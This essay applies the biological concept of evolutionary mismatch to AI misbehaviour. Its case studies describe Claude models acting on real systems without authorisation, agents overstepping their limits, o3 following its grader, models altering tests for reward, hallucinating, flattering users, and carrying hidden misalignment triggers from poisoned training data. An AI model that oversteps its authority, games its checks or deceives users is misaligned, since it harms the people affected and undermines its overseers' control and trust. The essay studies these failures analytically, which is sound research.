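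Anthropic first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. It changed its mind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which judges the models misaligned because they interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and were reckless, pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

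This judgement does not rule out a mismatch, since a mismatch can explain why a misaligned model acts against its developers' wishes. The agent in CoinRun is an example of both misalignment and mismatch. Anthropic also provides the best argument for a mismatch here. Many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may be inclined to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. That assumption would usually have been correct in training, much as a strongly polarized reflection used to indicate water.

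The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of it, the copies took 79% of the results as evidence that the system was real. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

This gap alone does not prove bias. Suppose the model had learned from experience that only one in 1,000 situations like this one is real. Seeing something 20 times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation would then raise the odds that its surroundings were real from 1:999 to 20:999, which is still a probability of only about 2%. A copy that started at even odds would reach about 95% from the same evidence, and both would be reasoning correctly.

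However, three independent signs of the same strength would together raise the probability that the environment was real to about 89%, and the model took almost 1,900 actions. The signs were not fully independent, because a simulation good enough to fake one would probably fake others too, but the model should still have become less confident over time that it was in a simulation. Instead, when Anthropic paused the run at different points and asked about real-world effects, the model acknowledged them less and less often for most of the run.

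Another experiment is harder to explain by a mistaken belief that the target was simulated. Anthropic restarted the run from a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan and added clearer signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time in either case. If the belief had been causing the behaviour, weakening it should have made the behaviour less common. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from following its original plan, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

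The mismatched trait may instead be persistence, which presumably helps a model complete difficult tasks in training. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic had developed training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded only giving up. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5 because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

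This explanation has two difficulties. The first is that training does not seem to have favoured the behaviour. In some training tasks with mock websites, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by pointing out that the websites were not real, but the rate fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. That would count against a mismatch on Cofnas's definition, which requires a lost function, but not on Lloyd and colleagues' definition. The second difficulty is that Anthropic objects to such acts even in a real simulation, partly because models cannot always tell whether they are in one. The behaviour was therefore already bad by U in training.

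Claude Opus 4.7 is a better candidate for mismatch. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the company's website was reachable from the exercise network and its name matched the fictional target's. Reachability is a good cue in a properly isolated exercise, where a model can reach only what is part of the exercise, but the configuration error made it misleading. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company was real, the model still acted on the site in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read the site without changing anything. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. We would expect corrections to have this effect if a misleading signal caused the failure.

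Still, being misled does not fully excuse Opus 4.7. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it to access a real company's system, the model conceded every time that nobody had. It could have asked itself the same question, but in reruns it did so only 1.5% of the time.

The incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 includes something like a fuel failure. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to abandon it did not work. Its tendency to stop when a task becomes impossible was intact, but the environment gave it no working way to do so. This explains why the run continued, but not why the model then turned to other people's machines.

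### Agents that apply a rule too widely

Some AI agents change after deployment even though the numbers inside the model stay the same. They write themselves instructions, reorganise their stored memories or build tools, and use these in later tasks. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such changes make agents less safe. The researchers simulated a personal assistant's workspace, with a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. An agent first worked through ordinary tasks and could update either its instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switched off updating and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely.

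The updates often made a useful habit too general. For example, after a task that required combining information from several parts of the user's life, an agent might adopt a rule to do so in all future tasks, and then reveal private details to someone who did not need them. Agents that had updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while matching agents without updates failed none.

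The zero results from how the researchers chose the tests. They kept tests that the unchanged agent passed, then reworded them up to five times to find versions that only the updated agent failed. Across all the versions they tried, updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, although it also comes from a search for cases where the updated agents did worse. It suggests that updating makes failures more common but that many would have occurred anyway.

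A close biological parallel is the water flea that grows armour in response to a chemical and then lives in a pond without predators. The agent's early tasks correspond to the flea's early environment, and the rule the agent writes corresponds to the armour. When updates are switched off, the agent keeps its rule as the flea keeps its armour. If the rule was safe in the tasks that produced it but unsafe later because the recipient or purpose had changed, the failure fits developmental mismatch well.

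But some of the rules may have been faulty from the beginning. Das and colleagues describe a tool that removed sensitive details only if the agent asked it to, rather than by default. Such a tool is badly made for any task involving private records. Agents that updated their tools failed most often, in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for agents that updated their instructions and 37.1% for those that updated their memory. The researchers also tested a system that read one model's written reasoning and tried to catch harmful answers in advance. The system caught around 90% of them when the agent had updated its instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when the agent had updated its tools. The reasoning can look harmless if the fault is in the tool.

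The feedback was also incomplete, because agents learned whether they had completed each early task but never received a safety score. If an agent had already disclosed too much in those tasks, the feedback would have encouraged behaviour that was bad by U, as a badly chosen reward does. Deciding between the two explanations requires checking whether the rule caused any harm in the tasks where the agent adopted it.

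Natural selection has tested the flea's response to the chemical over many generations, in ponds with and without predators, so the response is beneficial on average even though it sometimes fails. Nobody has shown this for the way these agents write rules. On the 720 tests, updated agents completed 340 tasks and unchanged agents 257, a gain of 83 tasks for 316 extra safety failures. At that rate, updating is worthwhile only if a safety failure does less than about a quarter as much harm as a completed task does good. The tests overstate the number of failures, so the real trade-off is probably better, but a single disclosure of someone's medical records could outweigh many completed tasks.

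### Falsehoods that earn marks

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers attribute such errors to both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, and post-training, in which developers adjust it to be a useful assistant.

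Pretraining produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. To see why, suppose we sort statements into true and false by counting as true those the model gives more than a certain probability. A model that often sorts statements wrongly will also often produce false ones, and under certain conditions the share of false statements it produces is at least about twice the share it sorts wrongly. Birthdays follow no general pattern, so a model that has seen too little about a person cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

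The theorem assumes that questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training, so errors arise even without deployment shift. Kalai and colleagues list shift as another possible cause, because questions very unlike those in training can lead a model to wrong answers.

A finished model can avoid these errors by declining to answer, as OpenAI points out in its summary of the work. Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing because of how people test them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average whenever there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance.

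They propose telling models in advance how confident they need to be. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, and the average score for guessing is

p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9,

which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

One might still call hallucination a mismatch between testing and real use. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, and add that people learn outside school the value of admitting uncertainty. A wrong date deceives nobody during a test but may mislead a user later, so the harm seems to begin when the model moves from testing to use.

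But this argument is too broad. Almost nothing a model does in training harms anyone, so every harmful behaviour would count as a mismatch, including that of the robot that learned in a simulator to drive through a work area. U therefore has to score a training situation as if it were real. Suppose a model is 30% sure of a date, and the developers value a correct answer at 1, a false one at −1 and an admission of ignorance at 0. A guess scores 0.3 on average under R, which doesn't penalise false answers, but 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 under U. Both figures are the same in the test and in use, so the badly chosen reward explains the guessing without any change of environment.

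This explanation is weakest in the step from tests to training. A test for comparing finished models is not a training reward, though a company that wants high scores has a reason to train for them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct way that training can reward confidence. When developers train a model on human judgements, the people who compare its answers often prefer confident, fluent ones, so the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. This also makes R differ from U in the training situations.

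A better case for mismatch concerns pretraining. When a model predicts an unknown birthday in a text, it is correct to spread its probability over all 365 dates, and nobody treats the prediction as a statement of fact. When people use the same probabilities to produce an answer, the model names a date and is almost always wrong. One could therefore reasonably say that guessing starts as a mismatch between pretraining and use, and persists because of badly chosen rewards in post-training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) would probably not draw this distinction, because *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*, refers to rewards in both stages.

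### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 became more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader over a training run. The invented documents they used to change those beliefs revealed this sensitivity but did not create it, so any explanation for it has to come from the training.

Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the model had simply become more responsive to such documents in general. They used choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Some documents implied that the grader favored one style while users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law favored the other. Over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence relative to the other three grew from early to late in training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other three against each other,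 so the change was specific to the grader. But the study covered only one training run of one family of models, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of the tests.

Training would favour such a trait if the grader sometimes rewarded something the developers do not want. Suppose this happens in a share m of training tasks, and that two equally capable models succeed at whatever they attempt. The model that does what the developers want earns an average reward of 1 − m, while the model that does what the grader rewards earns 1, an advantage of m.

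If m is zero, the two models earn the same reward in training, as moving right and looking for the coin did in CoinRun. The trait does no harm until after training, when the grader's judgments differ from what the developers want or there is no grader, so the failure would be a mismatch. If m is greater than zero, training rewards the behaviour that makes the trait unwanted. The trait is already bad by U in those training tasks, so the failure is a badly chosen reward. No grader is perfect, so m is rarely exactly zero. But real training stops short of the best possible policy, and a very small advantage may have no effect.

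Two other models show what happens when m is large. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on programming tasks that let them earn the reward by altering the tests meant to check their work. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's programming style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. After this training, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Rewarding the wrong behaviour therefore seems to strengthen a general tendency to follow the grader, though much more in some models than in others.

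The two explanations also call for different remedies. In CoinRun, adding a few levels with the coin in a random place greatly reduced the problem, because the reward favoured agents that looked for the coin. Adding tasks on which the grader and the developers disagree would make a grader-following model worse, because the grader would still award points for following it. The developers would have to correct the grader on those tasks. Even a perfect grader would only remove the advantage of following the grader, and training would still not favour a model that follows the developers.

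A badly chosen reward is therefore the more likely diagnosis for o3, but it is not certain. The diagnosis depends on how often the graders in o3's training rewarded something OpenAI did not want.

A model can also exploit a faulty reward without any notion of a grader. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. They do not call this reward-seeking, because the agent had no beliefs about how anyone scored it. The failure still comes from a badly chosen reward rather than a mismatch, because going in circles was already bad by U in the game where the agent learned to do it.

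### Bad behaviour behind a trigger

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure computer code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Several methods seem to prevent this, such as mixing the bad examples with good ones or training on good examples afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that these methods can hide the problem without removing it.

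In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but it gave some when the researchers changed the questions to mention the sea or fishing. For example, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

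The result for code was stronger. When 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples still gave misaligned answers to prompts with such cues.

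These triggers resemble the training context. The model behaves well in ordinary conversation and badly when something from the training environment reappears, which is the reverse of a mismatch. The harm also began in training, since a poisonous recipe is bad by U wherever the model writes it. In this kind of training, a badly chosen set of examples is the equivalent of a badly chosen reward.

However, the old environment returns only partly. A question about a fishing trip differs from a request for a recipe, and the misaligned answers were worse than anything in the training examples. The model carried over something like a rule to behave badly in a certain kind of context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models may learn different personas for different contexts. If so, the ordinary questions did not show that training had removed the bad behaviour, because they lacked the context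 that triggers it.

Inoculation prompting, the third method, needs a different verdict. Developers add a statement to the training prompts saying that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for instance that the model may cheat on a task. The aim is to stop the model from learning to cheat when nobody has allowed it. This worked on ordinary questions, but the inoculation prompt still triggered misaligned answers, as did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning.

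During training, the prompt gave the model permission to cheat on one task. A later prompt may have the same form but give no permission, or even forbid cheating, and the model responds as though it had permission. We could call this a signal failure, because it is closer to the mayfly on the solar panel than to the fish recipes. But if the model's answers go far beyond what the original prompt allowed, they would have been bad in training too, and the later prompt's misleading form explains only their timing.

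One can also describe the fish recipes and the insecure code as mismatches. The later training on good examples taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation, which is the old environment, but this good behaviour fails to carry over to prompts that look like code, which are the new one. The description is accurate, but it explains only why the later training failed as a remedy, not the bad behaviour itself, which came from the earlier examples.

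### Verdicts on the five cases

The table treats two of the cases in two parts, because the same kind of failure had different causes in different models or experiments.

| Case | Verdict | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 acts on real systems | At most partly a mismatch, since its belief in a simulation does not explain its actions | Its actions turn out to depend closely on whether it believes the target is real |
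| Claude Opus 4.7 acts on a real company | Probably a signal failure, made worse by a failure to check | It also ignored clear limits on its authority in training |
| Agents apply their own rules too widely | Developmental mismatch if the rule was safe at first | The rule already caused harm in the tasks where the agent adopted it |
| Models guess instead of admitting ignorance | Badly chosen reward, though the habit may start as a mismatch | Models admit ignorance on the kinds of question used in training and guess only on new kinds |
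| o3 sides with its grader | Probably a badly chosen reward | Its graders almost never rewarded anything the developers did not want |
| Bad examples leave a hidden trigger | Badly chosen examples, with harm when the old context returns | The triggers turn out to have nothing in common with the bad examples |
| Inoculation prompts leave a hidden trigger | Possibly a signal failure | The answers would have been unacceptable even under the original prompt |

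## Which past environment counts, and by whose standard the outcome is bad

The verdicts on o3, Claude and the other AI cases rested on the simplifying assumptions that training is a single environment and that every outcome can be judged by U, the score the developers would give if they could see all its effects. Biologists who diagnose mismatch often cannot make these assumptions, because a species evolves in many environments and what increases its fitness may not improve its welfare. They also have to decide how broadly to define "mismatch" and which trait has gone wrong. All four difficulties arise for AI too, though some are milder and some are worse.

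### Many environments behind one trait

In the 1960s the psychologist John Bowlby introduced the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" for the surroundings in which a species' behaviour evolved. For humans, people often imagine this as life on the African savanna. A species can occupy many environments while a single trait evolves, and it also changes its surroundings, so critics object that there is no single past environment to compare with the present.

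Griffiths and Bourrat reply that by a trait's past environment, biologists usually mean a set of numbers in a model of natural selection rather than a particular place and time. The numbers are a weighted sum of the environments that a population experienced over the period that explains the trait's present form. To study how people adapted to high altitude, for example, researchers try to work out which landscapes a population occupied. If a population alters its own surroundings, the model needs equations for the environment as well as for the organisms, but Bourrat and Griffiths do not think this is a reason to give up the idea of adaptation.

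The weighted sum requires good evidence about the past, which researchers often lack. It works best where something stayed much the same throughout human evolution and then changed recently. For example, worms and other many-celled parasites lived in people's guts for most of human history and have almost vanished from rich countries.

Morris (2018), in *Stranger in a strange land*, defines mismatch without reference to the past. He compares an organism's actual environment with its optimal one, in which an organism with that physiology would have the highest possible fitness. This may suit doctors, who want to know what would be good for their patients and not only what their patients' ancestors had. But by this definition, rainforests are mismatched to the poor soils they evolved on. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would do best among users who are never wrong, so it is mismatched to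 any real group of people. A chatbot with excellent judgement is mismatched too, because it would do better if nobody asked it a hard question. Developers could use the optimal environment to learn where a model would work best, but not whether anything relevant changed between training and use.

A weighted sum of past environments is therefore the better starting point for AI, but someone has to choose the weights. A language model usually goes through pretraining and then fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, people or other models then rate its answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) remark in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that such models learn to predict text and "then to tell people what they want to hear".

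Suppose a model tends to agree with any factual claim a user makes. Judging each claim independently would give the right answer 80% of the time, while agreeing gives the right answer whenever the claim is true. The table shows invented figures for how often claims are true at each stage. Most claims in the pretraining text are true, but the people who wrote the fine-tuning examples included many false ones to teach the model to correct them.

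| Stage | Agreeing is right | Independent judgement is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 90% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | 50% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75% | 80% |
| Use | 60% | 80% |

The habit of agreeing is mismatched if pretraining is the reference environment, because agreeing was better than the alternative then and is worse now. It isn't mismatched if either of the later stages is the reference, because agreeing was already worse by then. If the raters preferred agreeable answers anyway, the diagnosis would be a badly chosen reward. Averaging over the three stages doesn't settle whether the habit is mismatched, because the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, agreeing was right about 72% of the time in training, which is below 80%. If we weight the stages by the amount of text, and pretraining accounts for 98% of it, the figure is about 89%, which is above 80%.

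Griffiths and Bourrat's formula suggests using the period that explains the trait as the reference. If the model agreed with users as often before reinforcement learning as after it, pretraining probably explains the habit. If it rarely did so before raters were involved, reinforcement learning is the right reference. Developers can find out much more easily than biologists, because they can save a copy of the model at every stage and test it, while biologists can't test a series of human ancestors.

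AI also makes the problem harder because the stages of a model's training reward different things, whereas every environment in a species' past favored traits that increased fitness. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, and reinforcement learning rewards high ratings. The table could compare the stages only by the share of right answers, which may not have been the score at any of them.

The other complication is that a model can affect its own training environment, like the population that alters its surroundings. Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a model's outputs in pretraining have no effect on the text it sees next, but in reinforcement learning they can affect what it encounters later. For example, a model that agrees with a mistaken user gets a different reply from one that objects, so the situations it trains on depend partly on the habits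 it already had.

### Fitness, welfare, reward and intention

Every claim of mismatch assumes a standard of success. Bourrat and Griffiths illustrate this with a square peg, which is mismatched to a round hole only if it is supposed to go through the hole. They report that definitions in evolutionary medicine consistently use fitness as the standard, although researchers writing for the public may call something a mismatch because it makes people unhappy.

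Morris (2019), in *Be fruitful and multiply*, doubts that mismatch researchers are really studying fitness. Many of their hypotheses concern health, and health and fitness can diverge. Women today have fewer children than women in hunter-gatherer societies, have them later and breastfeed for less time. They therefore go through more menstrual cycles, which may contribute to their higher rate of breast cancer. But a cancer that develops long after a woman has had her children may hardly affect her fitness. Morris also imagines a childless woman of 30 who has been sterilized and has no siblings, aunts, uncles or cousins. Her fitness will stay close to zero, but her health can still get much better or worse.

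His solution is to treat mismatch as a guide to where doctors might look for remedies, not as an explanation of disease. That seems too restrictive, because a woman's evolved physiology can still explain why additional menstrual cycles cause cancer, whether or not the cancer leaves her with fewer descendants. A simpler solution is to state each time the standard by which the outcome is bad. Even nutrition has no single standard, because, as Griffiths and Bourrat point out, the balance of nutrients that is best for a long life differs from the one best for having many offspring.

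An AI system's behavior can be judged by at least three standards, which can conflict: the reward it receives, its developers' intentions, and the interests of the people it affects. Suppose a tenant in a shared house tells a chatbot that it must be safe to run a heater all night from a cheap extension lead. The chatbot agrees, and the tenant rates the answer highly. The answer succeeds by the standard of reward but fails if the developers intended the chatbot to give accurate advice. It also puts the other tenants at risk of a fire, though they took no part in the conversation. In other cases, the reward and the developers' intentions agree, and only outsiders suffer. If a company builds a model to write whatever advertisements its customers order, a misleading advertisement for the heater can satisfy both the company and its customer while harming the people who believe it.

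Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, similarly separate the goal that developers specify from the goal they intend, and both from the correct goal. The correct goal may depend on whom a system can affect. It may be fine for a personal assistant to follow its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user, but a system that could shape the future of humanity should not depend on one person's wishes.

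Developers who have kept the grader can calculate the reward for any answer, whereas biologists can usually only estimate fitness. Judging the outcome is harder for developers, because reporting that a model does harm requires deciding whose interests count. Biologists can measure fitness without asking whether it is a good thing.

### Whether training or intention fixes a function

The choice between reward and intention also affects what an AI system's parts are for. Butlin argues that training gives functions to a system's features for the same reason that natural selection does, since in both processes a feature lasts because of its effects. This account needs some restriction, because a leak in a gas hose may last by poisoning anyone who tries to repair it, yet poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who counts natural selection and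 learning from feedback among the processes that give functions, partly because they can produce complex systems that achieve results reliably.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that evolution and training both supply a standard for telling normal performance from abnormal performance. They therefore find it unimportant that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a network's numbers in the direction that reduces its errors.

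*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper about what the internal states of AI models represent, takes the opposite view. It proposes replacing "etiological" functions, which come from a thing's history, with "deployment functions", which come from what people design, deploy or use a system to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting text.

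It is hard to see how this view could apply to the parts of a neural network, since engineers do not know what most of them do and so can hardly intend them to do it. The philosopher Hurshman concludes that such parts have no functions of this kind. The conference paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans did not know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming plates was the minerals' function because it helped to achieve that. Likewise, the function of a part of a network is whatever it does to help the system achieve its intended purpose.

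The two views give different accounts of the warehouse robot. If training determines functions, the robot's line-following still performs its function in the second warehouse, and the failure is a mismatch. If intention determines them, a part malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution to the system's purpose. Following a yellow line into a work area contributes nothing to delivering crates, so the rule seems to malfunction on those trips, although it runs as it did before. On this view, a company that starts using a text predictor to answer medical questions would also give the predictor's parts new functions, and perhaps new malfunctions, without changing the model.

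The conference paper's best argument is that researchers who look inside AI models mostly want to predict failures and improve performance at the tasks people now use the models for, and what training once rewarded may be irrelevant to those goals. This is a good reason to judge a model's performance by its present purpose, but a weaker reason to ignore history when explaining a failure, because the present purpose cannot explain why the robot follows yellow lines. A diagnosis of mismatch needs both an explanation of how the trait came about, which training can provide, and a standard by which the trait now does badly, which people's intentions can provide.

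### When every drop in performance counts

Natural selection adapts organisms to conditions that have already passed, so every population is at least slightly out of date. Griffiths and Bourrat quote two behavioural ecologists who call it a "truism" that all organisms experience some such lag. If any drop in performance after any change is a mismatch, the term applies to nearly every living thing and every AI model in use, so we learn very little about any of them by applying it.

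One reply is that mismatch comes in degrees, as it does in Morris's account, so even if everything is mismatched to some extent, it is still useful to know which mismatches are large. This works well for comparing populations. It helps less with explaining a particular failure, because a model can be slightly mismatched in many ways that have nothing to do with that failure.

Comparing a trait with an alternative already excludes changes that make life equally hard for everyone. A second restriction would make the class more informative. The diagnosis would have to name a feature of the old environment that the trait's success depended on, and the loss of that feature would have to explain the harm. Scurvy meets both conditions. Morris explains that most mammals make their own vitamin C, but the ancestors of monkeys, apes and humans lost the ability, presumably because they ate plenty of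 fruit. Being unable to make vitamin C is dangerous only where food contains too little of it, as on long sea voyages. The missing feature is vitamin C in the diet, and the alternative trait is the ability to make it.

Suppose a language model answers from memory when someone asks who governs a country. Looking up the answer would have been no better while the training data was current, but it is better after an election brings in a new leader. This is a mismatch because the habit depended on the facts staying the same. A drop in the same model's score is not a mismatch if it happens because users start asking harder mathematics questions and every comparable model's score drops too. The restriction also excludes the robot that took a shortcut through a work area in its original warehouse, because the shortcut did as much harm before the move as after it.

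It excludes some cases that biologists want to count as mismatch, such as a water flea that grows useless armour in one of its normal ponds. For AI this seems acceptable, since developers should not blame the conditions of use for an error that was just as common in training.

Developers can often check whether they have named the right feature of the past environment by restoring it, which is rarely possible for a species. But it is also easier to name a feature too hastily with AI, because almost every prompt differs in some way from everything in the training data, so there is almost always a difference to blame.

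### Outcomes that are not traits

Atherosclerosis, the artery disease that Lloyd and colleagues discuss, is an outcome of several older traits and not a trait itself, so we cannot ask how well it used to work. One hypothesis about short sight, which Morris describes without endorsing, shows how many steps such an outcome can involve:

1. Some modern foods make the body's tissues less responsive to insulin.
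2. The pancreas compensates by producing more insulin.
3. The additional insulin raises the level of a growth factor in the blood.
4. The growth factor weakens a signal that normally stops the eye from growing.
5. The eye grows too long and focuses light in front of the retina.

Each step after the first could be a normal response to the one before it. If the hypothesis is right, the new environment acts on how tissues respond to food, so the mismatched trait is not in the eye.

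"Deception" and "sycophancy" (telling users what they want to hear) may also name outcomes rather than causes. A chatbot can mislead someone because it guesses when it does not know, agrees with a mistaken user, or hides a broken rule to protect its reward. Sycophancy includes praising poor work and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and these habits could have different histories. If the people who objected during training were nearly always right, giving way was a sensible response to a reliable cue, and it is mismatched among users who object without good reason. If raters liked compliments, the praise comes from a badly chosen reward. Some sycophancy would then be a mismatch and some would not, so each habit would need its own diagnosis.

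A reasonable rule is to treat two behaviours as separate traits if selection or training could change one without the other. Breeding experiments can sometimes show this in animals, but slowly, whereas AI researchers can intervene on a model directly. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without being given the board or the rules. Researchers trained simple programs called probes to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe might detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also edited the activity to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to match.

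The same method could show whether flattery and giving way are one trait. Researchers would look for an internal state that drives the flattery, alter it, and see whether the model also stops giving way. The results may not match our categories. Training a model on insecure code can make it praise Nazis, and few people would have listed writing insecure code and praising Nazis as the same trait. Biologists can at least begin with organs they can see, whereas most names for AI behaviour come from human virtues and vices.

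### Contraception and ice cream

These difficulties all appear in a long-running argument about what human evolution shows about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that natural selection favoured humans according to one simple quantity, inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Yet people do not pursue it. They want sex and good food, which used to result in surviving children, and they invented contraception once they were clever enough. Yudkowsky concludes that even very thorough training on an exact objective does not put that objective into the mind it produces. An AI could behave well during training and then pursue something else when it became more capable.

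Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, makes a similar argument. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, the blogger tailcalled replies to both writers that evolution also made bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. It is unclear how much this matters, because Yudkowsky needs only one example of a mind that does not share the objective that shaped it, and trees have no minds.

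Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, makes the more serious objection that fitness was never the objective. If a moth breeder lets mostly the pale moths reproduce, the genes for pale wings will have higher fitness, but the breeder is selecting for paleness, and fitness only measures how strongly. Selection in nature also favours particular traits, and those traits change. Among peppered moths, it favoured pale wings, then dark ones, then pale ones again. Selection can even reduce a population's average fitness. If some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, trees may take over and use energy for wood that the bushes used for fruit. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports the first part of this objection. It argues that fitness, under each of four definitions, measures the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without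 mentioning fitness.

Sotala's point counts against saying that evolution had a goal and failed to pass it on, but we can still use fitness as a standard, because a standard need not be anyone's goal. Contraception is a bad outcome by that standard because it reduces fitness, but it has greatly improved the welfare of many of the people who use it, so this part of the dispute is about which standard to use. Developers, unlike natural selection, have intentions, and they will care if a model departs from them, whether or not the reward was ever a "target" in Sotala's sense.

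Sotala also thinks contraception changed less than Yudkowsky suggests. Foragers limited their families by killing or neglecting infants, so the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children. People have always wanted children among other things, and most still do. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted them. Critics reply that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. They add that contraception has had large effects wherever people have adopted it. The disagreement is mainly about how much the environment changed, and historical evidence could help settle it.

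Another rejoinder concerns sperm banks. A man who donated regularly could have hundreds of children with little effort or expense, yet hardly any men try, even those who understand evolution well. Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks in the past, so selection never favoured an urge to use them. That is true, but a biologist would explain why some island birds do not fear cats in the same way. Before sperm banks existed, indifference to them had no effect on how many descendants a man had, but now it means he has far fewer than he could. By the standard of fitness, this is a mismatch on Lloyd and colleagues' definition, and Sotala's explanation supports the diagnosis. He rejects the further claim that men once had the goal of spreading their genes and lost it.

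Some of the disagreement is about which trait to compare. Sotala stresses that our motives have lasted, and that ancient people would have understood why anyone would want to destroy a disease. One of his critics stresses how different the resulting actions are. Curiosity and the fear of death once led people to test which plants were edible, and later led them to eradicate smallpox. How much has changed therefore depends on whether the trait is the motive or the behaviour. For AI the behaviour may matter more, because a familiar motive in a much more capable system could lead to actions that nobody saw in training.

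The dispute about ice cream is largely about timescale. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, denies that a taste for ice cream is a case of misgeneralization. When someone eats ice cream, the brain's reward system responds and makes them more likely to eat it again, as we should expect reward to do. Evolution produced that reward system, but each person learns from scratch in the surroundings they are born into, so no one alive today was trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one. Pope compares an ancient hunter and a modern child to two copies of a system with different training data. In his view, an AI would acquire a bad habit in the same way only if its developers rewarded that habit during training.

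Critics answer that both processes are training. Selection shapes the reward system over many generations, and the reward system shapes a person's habits over a lifetime. Griffiths and Bourrat's separation of timescales allows both sides to be right. On the evolutionary timescale, the trait is the tendency to find sweet, fatty food rewarding. This tendency once led people to scarce nourishment, and it is mismatched where it now leads them to overeat. On the timescale of a single life, the trait is the learned habit of eating ice cream. The person still lives in the environment where the habit formed, so no shift has occurred. If the habit is harmful, the fault lies in what the brain rewards, which corresponds to a badly chosen reward in AI training. If the habit does no harm, as with an occasional cone, it is not a mismatch on either timescale.

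Pope and his critics still disagree about which of the two processes AI training resembles. Pope prefers the comparison with a lifetime, because developers choose the training data and can correct the rewards as they go, while evolution could only adjust the reward system from one generation to the next. His critics point out that a trained language model still picks up new information within each conversation, so its training may correspond to evolution and each conversation to a lifetime. They add that developers, too, can reward the wrong thing because it is easier to measure.

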